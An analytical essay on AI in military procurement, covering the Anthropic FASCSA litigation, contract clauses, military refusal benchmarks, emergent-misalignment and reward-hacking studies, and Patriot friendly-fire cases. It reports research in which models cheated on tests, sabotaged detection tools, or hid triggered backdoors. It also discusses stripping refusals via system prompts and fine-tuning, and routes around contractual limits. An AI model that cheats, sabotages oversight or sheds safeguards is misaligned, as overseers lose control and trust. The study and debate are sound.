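Anthropic lost its FASCSA case in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The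 government had presented evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate in combat, and the majority found this fear reasonable even if Anthropic meant no harm. Judge Henderson dissented because she read FASCSA as also requiring malicious intent.

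Some of that evidence looks weaker in Lin's ruling. She describes a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, probably the same one, in which staff were using the commercial version of Claude, not the government version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. She also notes that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to the operation that one of his executives had asked about. These facts don't refute the majority, which had to decide only whether the fear was reasonable, not whether it was correct.

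The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin concluded that officials were retaliating against speech, whereas the appeals court held that they were responding to a rejected contract term. Michael's memo supports both readings, because in it he complains of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and of terms that would limit the Pentagon more than the law does.

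On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

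Until it does, the FASCSA designation stands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Anthropic had told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Any company considering a similar limit on what it permits now has to allow for that risk.

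On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He said its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's commercial policy, which is stricter than its policy for Pentagon work and which a weapons manufacturer would normally accept when buying Claude.

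### The clauses compared

The contracts limit military use in three ways. A fixed exception forbids a specific use even if the law changes. A moving limit forbids whatever current law or policy forbids, so officials can change it without amending the contract. A technical limit restricts where or how the software runs.

| Text | Wording | Kind of limit | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's memo, January 2026 | "any lawful use" | Moving | New law |
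| Agreements of 1 May 2026 | "lawful operational use" | Moving | New law |
| Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | Fixed | Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI's contract, on weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require "human control" | Moving, though OpenAI disputes this | New law, regulation or Pentagon policy |
| OpenAI's contract, on deployment | "cloud-only deployment" | Technical | A new agreement to install the model elsewhere |

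OpenAI lists three "red lines", one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." This is as firm as Anthropic's exception, but the contract clause is weaker. It allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the Pentagon to use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the limit doesn't apply where no such rule exists. OpenAI repeated the limit without this condition in July 2026, saying that its Pentagon contracts don't allow its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

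OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines the published wording against Supreme Court precedent and the leading treatise on American contract law, and concludes that OpenAI appears to be wrong. The wording partly supports this conclusion. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control mentions only "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. Whether later changes apply matters in practice because the Pentagon is due to update the directive.

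OpenAI moved closer to a fixed exception on surveillance. Its original clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing authorities. Two days later, OpenAI added that nobody may intentionally use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The addition addresses a gap in the law that worried Amodei. It is still limited, since it opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional or deliberate surveillance. Amodei had also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which a ban on deliberate surveillance does not cover.

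The Decoder's *OpenAI signs Pentagon deal for classified AI networks* points out a similar difference in the companies' public language. Anthropic opposed fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "human responsibility for the use of force". Oversight requires a person who can step in before the weapon fires, but responsibility can be assigned afterwards, even to a commander who was not supervising the weapon.

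### A drone swarm under each clause

Suppose a unit wants a language model to run a swarm of forty armed drones. The drones send it descriptions of what their cameras detect, the model chooses targets and assigns a drone to each, and the drones attack without anyone approving the choices.

If the contract allows all lawful purposes and nothing else limits the AI's use, the company has no say in how the government uses it. Permission to harm then depends only on the government's reviews under Directive 3000.09.

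Anthropic's exception forbids this swarm regardless of what the officials decide. The unit might avoid the ban by adding an officer who confirms all forty targets in two minutes, which leaves three seconds for each. It is unclear whether that would still be "lethal autonomous warfare", because the phrase doesn't specify how much human review is enough. The exception would also permit software like Lavender if an officer approved each name, so it does little to prevent careless review.

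OpenAI's weapons clause applies only if some rule requires human control of this swarm. If senior officials decide that the swarm allows the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that Directive 3000.09 requires, the clause arguably does not apply, even though the request crosses OpenAI's published red line. Tying the clause to the rules as they stood in February 2026 would not change this, because the directive already allowed autonomous weapons that pass its reviews.

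The remaining limit is that the model must run in the cloud. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge deployment", which means running the model on the weapon itself, and its contract rules that out. This is an obstacle for a drone that has to work alone, because a model on a distant server cannot send it a target if an enemy jams the radio link. But while the link works, the model could choose targets for all forty drones. The unit could also ask the model to help write and train a small target-recognition program, then load that program onto the drones without any OpenAI model leaving the cloud.

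OpenAI also keeps control of its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards that run around the model. It can update these filters and does not have to supply a model without them. If they detected the swarm request, they could block it, which would make them the only limit here that works without agreement from anyone at the Pentagon. That independence may also make them the least secure limit. It is unclear how OpenAI's discretion fits with the ban on supplier restrictions in the White House's June memorandum.

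### Who should decide

The government's first argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out a software company's board. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. A firm that makes artillery shells does not choose the targets, and a firm whose model becomes part of every headquarters would have far more leverage than a shell maker. There is also a practical argument against letting each supplier set its own list of forbidden uses. Maven's users now move between models from several suppliers, so an officer under attack would have to remember which rules applied to which model. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, getting an exception might also have required a telephone call.

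Suppliers can answer that they are not claiming authority over the war. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's charge that he wanted to seize a veto. A company that declines to sell for one purpose leaves the government free to buy elsewhere or build its own. The company may also know things the customer does not. In January Amodei told Michael that his proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". An aircraft manufacturer that forbids take-off above a certain weight is not taking command of the air force, and people would blame it if it kept quiet about the limit and the aircraft crashed.

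This argument from reliability belongs to the design-level view. Anthropic was withholding permission for one use because it expected errors that no permission would cover. But the argument would no longer hold if later models passed demanding tests. The Pentagon could also always say that its own testers should judge reliability, a job that Directive 3000.09 gives to officials who include Michael.

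The argument about law, by contrast, gets stronger as models improve. A statute written when analysts had to read files one at a time may not prohibit surveillance that was impractical then, and a contract allowing "all lawful purposes" would let the government carry it out. Elected legislators ought to close such a gap, but until they do, somebody has to choose a default. The Pentagon's clause permits the new use, while Anthropic's forbids it. Neither default is neutral, but a company's refusal is easier to reverse than a surveillance system that agencies have come to depend on.

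The strongest democratic argument therefore supports the Pentagon's right to buy from other companies, which nobody contested. It gives much weaker support to the order that cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, because a supplier can hardly veto a customer's decisions once the customer has stopped buying from it.

### What a company can check

A contractual limit restrains the customer only if the supplier can discover a breach or the customer chooses to comply. Anthropic relied almost entirely on the customer to comply. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not change the model, switch it off or read the prompts. The government version recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the scoring system could not block anything.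 Anthropic therefore could not enforce its ban on lethal autonomous warfare. Officials could have ignored the ban without the company's knowledge, yet they fought over its wording.

OpenAI says its arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It runs filters on the traffic and has engineers with security clearances working alongside the government. If these engineers see enough, OpenAI could learn of a breach and end the contract. But clearance does not give them access to every operation, and an engineer who did see a breach could not freely describe it to the public.

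The filters can also produce more false flags than correct ones. If a classified network handled 100,000 requests a day and 20 of them broke the contract, a filter that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would produce 18 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Reviewers could read all 118 requests in a day, but that might not be enough, because whether a request breaks the contract often depends on how the answer is used. A request to rank forty vehicles by threat has the same words whether an officer studies the answer for an hour or a program sends it straight to the drones. To tell those cases apart, OpenAI would need to see the system that receives the answer, which may belong to the military or another contractor.

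The Pentagon can see how its officers use a model, but it cannot fully inspect what training has put into one. In his memo, Michael warned of hidden biases in a "black box", and government lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivery whatever the contract allowed. Lin replied that the same is true of every such model, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before they approve it. The appeals court gave the concern more weight. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, in the court's view, the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even though the company cannot alter the model after delivery. On that reasoning, officials could still treat Anthropic as a risk even if it signed an "all lawful purposes" clause, because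 Claude might refuse an order that the contract allows.

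## Language models that refuse military questions

A language model may refuse a request that the Pentagon's contract allows. AI developers say a model refuses when it declines to answer or act because it treats the request as unsafe or forbidden. Companies train their models to do this long before a ministry signs a contract, and signing one does not change the software. For example, a captain might ask a model to rank six enemy lorries for attack. Even if the law allows the attack, the captain's commander has approved the mission and the contract covers the question, the model may still refuse because its developers trained it not to help members of the public kill people.

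### Getting permission into the model

Someone therefore has to build the permission into the software. The simplest way is to change the model's instructions, usually in a system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation. The prompt might state that all users are officers planning lawful operations. Engineers can also loosen the filters outside the model. Neither step changes the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that its developers adjusted during training until it declined examples of harmful requests.

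Arkin's governor stored each prohibition as a readable rule, so an officer could find the one that had blocked a shot. A language model's weights contain no such readable rules, so developers learn what it refuses mainly by asking it questions. When a request fails, the officer who made it may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it.

A buyer who wants to stop a model from refusing military questions needs to know what causes the refusals. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026), a December 2025 memo from the White House budget office lists "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters" among the added controls that a vendor reselling another company's model may have to disclose. The memo is about political neutrality, and it encourages but does not require agencies to apply its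 rules to national security systems, so the Pentagon has to negotiate such disclosure itself for the classified networks.

Companies disagree about how much of a model's refusal behavior a military customer should be able to remove. When the Pentagon wanted ChatGPT on GenAI.mil in early 2026, it asked for "all lawful uses". Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, explains that this meant OpenAI couldn't impose its own restrictions, for moral or technical reasons. Read literally, that would rule out trained refusals too, since a model that declines lawful requests still imposes a restriction the company gave up in the contract.

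For its later deal on classified networks, OpenAI said it would not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It also claimed that other AI companies had reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies, but it named no company and offered no evidence. The claim doesn't fit Anthropic well. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary that draws partly on private sources, reports that Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for classified networks, still refused some requests and also had separate classifiers. Judge Lin's later ruling contradicts the commentary's claim that the classifiers could block requests, but not its report that the model itself refused some.

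### Questions chosen to provoke a refusal

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tried to measure how often language models refuse soldiers' questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that soldiers would ask fairly often and that current models would probably refuse. The researchers then put the questions to 31 public models and three military ones.

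Their software searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another language model, the judge, classified the reply as a refusal, a deflection (a vague answer or a change of subject) or a statement that the tested model lacked the information. The researchers had first used the judge alone, but it marked many full answers as refusals. They found that the unsafe content usually triggered the judge's safety training, causing it to misinterpret its task.

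DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, answered 66.7% of the questions, or about 147. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 46.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%. GPT-5.2 answered 4.2%, and GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, answered 1.5%, or about three questions. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest rate of outright refusal, at 98.2%.

Some of the variation came from choices that nobody would normally call giving or withholding permission. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions with step-by-step reasoning off and 16.6% with it on, so an officer who turned it on to improve the answers would have had far more questions go unanswered. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank reply to 12.8% of the questions, which the researchers attribute to filters. They counted blanks separately because filters are much easier to change than a model's trained behaviour.

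Wording also affected whether the models answered. The researchers had three language models write variations on the veterans' questions and kept the 1,500 that the same models rated highest. Every model in the study answered a larger share of these than of the originals. GPT-4.1's share rose from 12.5% to 47.3%, although the subjects were similar. If phrasing affects a soldier's chance of an answer this much, officials can't use a list of topics to describe what the model permits.

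Employees of EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells military language models, wrote the study. High refusal rates in general-purpose models strengthen the company's case for buying specialised ones, and its own models are in the comparison. The veterans' questions are private, so outsiders cannot check whether each one is as routine and legitimate as the company believes. Still, one result is more credible because it is awkward for the company. EdgeRunner 20B, which the company had tuned for military work, answered only 3% of the questions, the same share as gpt-oss-20b, the OpenAI model it had started from.

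Training a model on army material had therefore not stopped it from refusing questions about what armies do. Another of the company's products, EdgeRunner Medium, answered 63.7%. The company built it on a model from the French developer Mistral, but the study gives no score for the Mistral model alone, so it isn't clear how much the military tuning contributed. The researchers also reduced refusals in one of their own models, which lowered its performance on other military tasks by about 2% on average.

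These percentages do not measure the share of a headquarters' daily requests that a model would refuse. Suppose that 5% of those requests resemble the veterans' questions, and that a model refuses 95% of those and 0.3% of the rest. It would refuse about one request in twenty overall. Most staff officers might hardly notice, but an officer who worked on targets or explosives all day would find the model nearly useless.

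The figures also describe public models, which the researchers mostly reached through ordinary commercial services. The developer of such a service can't tell whether a question about terrorist tactics comes from a soldier defending against them or from someone who wants to use them. Refusing both may be a sensible policy for the public but a bad one for a restricted network whose users all hold clearances. The study shows that the public policy is in the models' weights, but not that the policy was a mistake.

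### Questions about the rules

*ARMOR 2025*, the test of military rules on which the best models averaged about 95%, found almost no refusals. Johns and colleagues counted any reply that didn't pick one of the options as a refusal, and only six of their 21 models produced any. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most questions, nine of 519 (1.7%). Together, the models refused about 0.3% of the time.

Two models that took both tests show how far apart the results are.

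| | FitzGerald and colleagues | Johns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 221 requests written by Army veterans | 519 multiple-choice questions that language models drafted from military documents |
| Selection | Likely to provoke a refusal | Checked by hand to avoid violence |
| GPT-5 Mini | Answered 3.5% | Refused none, 94.3% correct |
| DeepSeek R1 | Answered 66.7% | Refused 1.3%, 92.6% correct |

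GPT-5 Mini refused nearly all of the veterans' questions in EdgeRunner's study but none of the questions in *ARMOR 2025*. DeepSeek R1 refused less often than any other public model in EdgeRunner's study but had the second-highest refusal rate in *ARMOR 2025*.

The selection of questions explains much of the gap. EdgeRunner's veterans looked for requests that would trigger a model's safety training. Johns and colleagues reviewed their questions to avoid violence, because they wanted any refusals to reflect a poor grasp of military rules rather than a reaction to alarming words. Some of their questions are plainly innocuous, such as how an ethics official should respond when a military service asks whether a senior officer's financial disclosure has been reviewed.

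The kind of help also differs, since a soldier planning an operation may ask the model for something he will act on, while a multiple-choice question about when troops may fire requires it only to recognise a rule from a public manual. Even so, words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered a few refusals in *ARMOR 2025*, including some by Claude 3.5 Haiku on questions about weapons control status. Johns and colleagues point out that refusals, though rare, tended to involve matters on which a unit might badly need help, such as when it may fire or how it must treat detainees.

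### Knowing a rule and applying it

A high score on *ARMOR 2025* is weaker evidence than it may appear. In one sample question, a unit acting in self-defence "identifies hostile intent from an opposing force". The correct answer is that the unit's force may exceed the threat in means and intensity, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what the situation requires. The wrong options demand either exactly equal force or the lowest possible force regardless of the mission. A model can pick the right answer by knowing the text, or perhaps just by avoiding the two most rigid options.

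The question also states that hostile intent exists, which is the hardest thing to determine. At a real checkpoint, somebody has to decide whether a driver who hasn't slowed down is attacking, has failed brakes or didn't see the sign. A model that states the rule correctly will still give the wrong advice if the report it receives calls a frightened driver hostile. Arkin's governor had the same weakness in the case of the misread mourners, and better knowledge of the law would not fix it.

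Johns and colleagues found some of this difficulty even within their test. Models were better at identifying facts stated in the question than at weighing competing values, and even strong models scored lower on questions about detainees and moral reasoning. When asked to justify an action, some models invented rules. The researchers acknowledge that their test leaves out enemy deception, uncertain sensor data and multi-step plans. They interpret a good score as competence in structured judgments, "not as readiness for autonomous use".

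They suggest a second program that would check a model's output against doctrine and pass doubtful cases to a person. This resembles Arkin's governor, but with a language model in place of formal logic. It could catch advice that contradicts a stated fact, such as a plan to fire on a vehicle that the report identifies as an ambulance, but it could not catch a mistake in the report itself.

Neither test can show whether a model that answers lawful questions would also help with a crime, and this gap matters more for permission than any of the scores. Every question in EdgeRunner's set is legitimate in the company's view, and Johns and colleagues treat every refusal as a failure. A model that never refused anything would therefore have no refusals counted against it on either test. Neither test includes, for example, a sergeant who asks how to make a prisoner's death look like an accident.

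Arkin thought that a robot should refuse an unlawful order, as a soldier must. Johns and colleagues are closer to that view, since they want "calibrated refusals" that separate lawful requests from prohibited ones. FitzGerald and colleagues aim for zero refusals in closed military models. They would keep some safety behaviours, such as those against harassment and sexual material, and drop only those that stop soldiers from carrying out a mission. But a refusal can obstruct a mission or prevent a crime, depending on the order, and a developer who removes refusals by subject has to decide which it will do before anyone gives the order.

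There is a serious argument for a refusal rate of zero. Commanders, courts and military lawyers already judge orders, and they have evidence that a model lacks. A model that mistakes a lawful order for a crime may leave soldiers under fire without help and with no way to appeal. The argument is weaker where an army uses the model so fast, or for so many decisions, that people no longer review each one, because a refusal may then be the only thing that stops the process.

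### "Minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026 it emerged that the Pentagon had tried to write low refusal rates into a contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a document, labelled P00003, that the outlet obtained through its lawsuit over AI contracts. The document expands OpenAI's 2025 agreement to build prototypes. OpenAI's deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

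OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates.'" He said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the final contract doesn't contain it.

The Pentagon's account changed several times. When the outlet asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then said there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He suggested the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure what it was or why the Pentagon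 had released it. He promised a full explanation, but later stopped responding.

Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the right one would follow, but gave no definite date. A Pentagon spokesman later said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". No final text appears to have come out since.

The Intercept has some evidence for its account. It asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked "draft". A separate page, signed by both parties on 6 February, also indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003. But a draft and a final text can carry the same version number, so the signature doesn't prove that OpenAI accepted this wording. Both parties now deny that it did, and OpenAI's denial has been consistent. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses.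 OpenAI's account is more likely to be right, though the Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the signed text.

The contract of 27 February, which put OpenAI's models on classified networks, still has a heading about testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The government blacked out everything under that heading, so the public doesn't know how the parties now define these models or how often they expect them to refuse.

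Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the disputed phrase probably referred to "little or no safeguards". A milder reading is that the Pentagon wanted fewer mistaken refusals of the kind EdgeRunner counted. A low refusal rate is consistent with either reading. Suppose officers send 1,000 requests, 10 of which break the contract. A model that refuses exactly those 10 has a refusal rate of 1%. A model that refuses nothing has a rate of zero, so it satisfies "minimal" better, even though it helps with all 10 violations. A clause meant only to reduce mistaken refusals could have set a limit on refusals of lawful requests and a separate minimum for refusals of forbidden ones.

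Such a clause would also have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public promises. OpenAI told Biddle in a statement that its tools refuse uses that cross its red lines. Refusal is therefore part of how the company enforces its contract, and a promise to minimise refusals would have weakened the limits OpenAI says it won.

According to both OpenAI and The Intercept, the Pentagon asked the developer to change its model for lawful military work. Officials evidently thought that written permission alone would not be enough. This supports the authorisation claim in a practical sense, since a model that refuses military questions becomes useful for harm only after somebody deliberately changes it. But the claim is supported only for models that refuse, and DeepSeek R1 answered two thirds of the veterans' questions without anyone giving it special permission.

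### Whether a permission stays where it is put

When developers train a model on examples in which it does something normally forbidden, it may learn a narrow exception or something much broader, and the examples alone don't determine which. Developers can't assume the exception will stay narrow, as it does for soldiers, who don't become more likely to rob a shop because an order allows them to shoot at a convoy.

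Betley, Tan and colleagues came across the broad kind of learning in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding exchanges. In each one, a user asks for ordinary help with a program, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

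The most useful control kept the same code but changed the request, so that the user asks for insecure code and gives a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. A model trained on these exchanges learned to write the same flawed code, but the broad misconduct largely disappeared. The difference must lie in what the examples imply about the assistant, which betrays users' trust in the original set but does what they ask in the control.

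In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The model gave bad answers to unrelated questions about half the time when the marker was present and almost never when it was absent. Anyone who tested the model without knowing the marker would have judged it safe.

Later work has confirmed the effect and begun to explain it. A version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in as many as half of cases for some models. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that a model can learn harmful behaviour in only one subject, but they had to add a training penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training tended towards general misconduct, which fitted the examples more efficiently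 and was more stable. Developers therefore have to work deliberately to keep a permission narrow.

Anthropic found a similar spread in conditions closer to those in which companies train models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the grading software records a pass. They then trained the model on real programming tasks that it could cheat on, rewarding it whenever the tests passed. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of cases.

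In a method they call inoculation prompting, the researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, for example because it would help them find weaknesses in the tests. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. According to the researchers, a model that cheats against its instructions learns to be a rule-breaker, while one that cheats with permission learns only that this trick is allowed here.

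Neither study tested military permission or trained a model on lawful targeting questions to see how it then treated civilians who asked for advice. The results bear on the question only by analogy, and the analogy could support either conclusion.

On an optimistic reading, a soldier who asks a lawful question and gets a straight answer is more like the student in the security class than the deceived programmer, because the assistant isn't betraying anyone who relies on it. The two studies suggest that the permission is less likely to spread if developers also state in the training examples who is asking, under what authority and for what purpose. On this view, explicit permission has a value unrelated to law because it changes what the model learns from the same act.

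The less hopeful version is that a model that has learned to help with attacks when a request mentions an authorised mission may do so for anyone who types those words, because the stated purpose is only text and the model cannot check a commander's signature. The experiment with the marker suggests that such behaviour could also stay hidden in ordinary tests. Some military answers are also meant to help kill people, whereas a flawed program written for a class injures nobody.

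This affects where an army should put its permission. Officials can restrict a permission in the system prompt or filters to certain users and withdraw it the same day, whereas one trained into the weights is present in every copy of the model. FitzGerald and colleagues recognise part of this danger, and say that developers must protect military models with the best available security and keep them away from vulnerable people. But permission in the system prompt or filters may not be enough if the model's trained refusals survive a change of instructions.

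Testing for spread would take more than counting refusals. In Anthropic's study, ordinary chat-style safety training made the cheating model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks by itself as an agent. EdgeRunner's questions and *ARMOR 2025* both evaluate a model by its replies to questions. An army that relied on them to approve a model for planning or for running other software would not have tested it as an agent, the setting in which Anthropic found that misconduct persisted.

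## Patriot missiles in 2003 and the Minab school in 2026

American forces have killed people by mistake while holding valid permission to fire at something else. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after classifying them as enemy missiles. On 28 February 2026, American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which the military still listed as a naval facility. Nobody with authority had permitted an attack on friendly airmen or schoolchildren, so these deaths were unauthorised harm. They contradict the causal claim unless humans alone caused the mistakes.

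### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches the screens. Its computer uses criteria written by programmers to classify what the radar detects, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In 2003 the batteries' job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that they had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The board counted up to 40 American batteries and 22 from four allied countries. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* gives 41 American and 13 allied batteries.

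In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the jet began to descend, a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired. The interceptor killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

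The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found that several faults had combined. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to that query. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

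Identification friend or foe (IFF) is the system that sends and answers the queries. The Tornado should have answered in Mode 4, an encrypted form. Ground crew had checked this mode before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the flight. They thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Procedures existed for flying without IFF, but the airmen did not know they needed them. The battery also had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry concluded that this made the accident more likely.

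The Patriot crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, referring to the crew working alone rather than to the machine.

The inquiry says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, gives less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Hawley doesn't explain the difference, and the two figures may be measured from different moments. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer was likely to reclassify it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had covered generic threats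 rather than false alarms. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, operators had lost some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky.

US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew's permission covered missiles attacking the battery and gave them no general authority to shoot at aircraft. The Tornado came under that permission only because the computer had misclassified it.

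### An order to get ready

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where objects are much easier to confuse. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles left too little time for people to take part in every step.

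After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. In Hawley's account, radar interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the supposed target, the interceptor switched on its seeker, detected one of the F/A-18s and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

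The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's version, which differs from Hawley's. Two batteries and the command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the other two more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles to be launched. In this account, a person deliberately permitted an attack on the wrong object, whereas in Hawley's nobody decided to fire at that moment, and the permission came from a mode that somebody had selected earlier. The two accounts may describe the same spoken order, since Hawley calls the director's order "tantamount to an order to engage". Hawley had read documents from the official inquiries, but he published his account more than 13 years after the event.

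American Patriot batteries fired at 11 targets in the war. Two of these, or about 18%, were friendly aircraft, and the shootdowns killed three airmen. In another incident that spring, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it, without hurting anyone.

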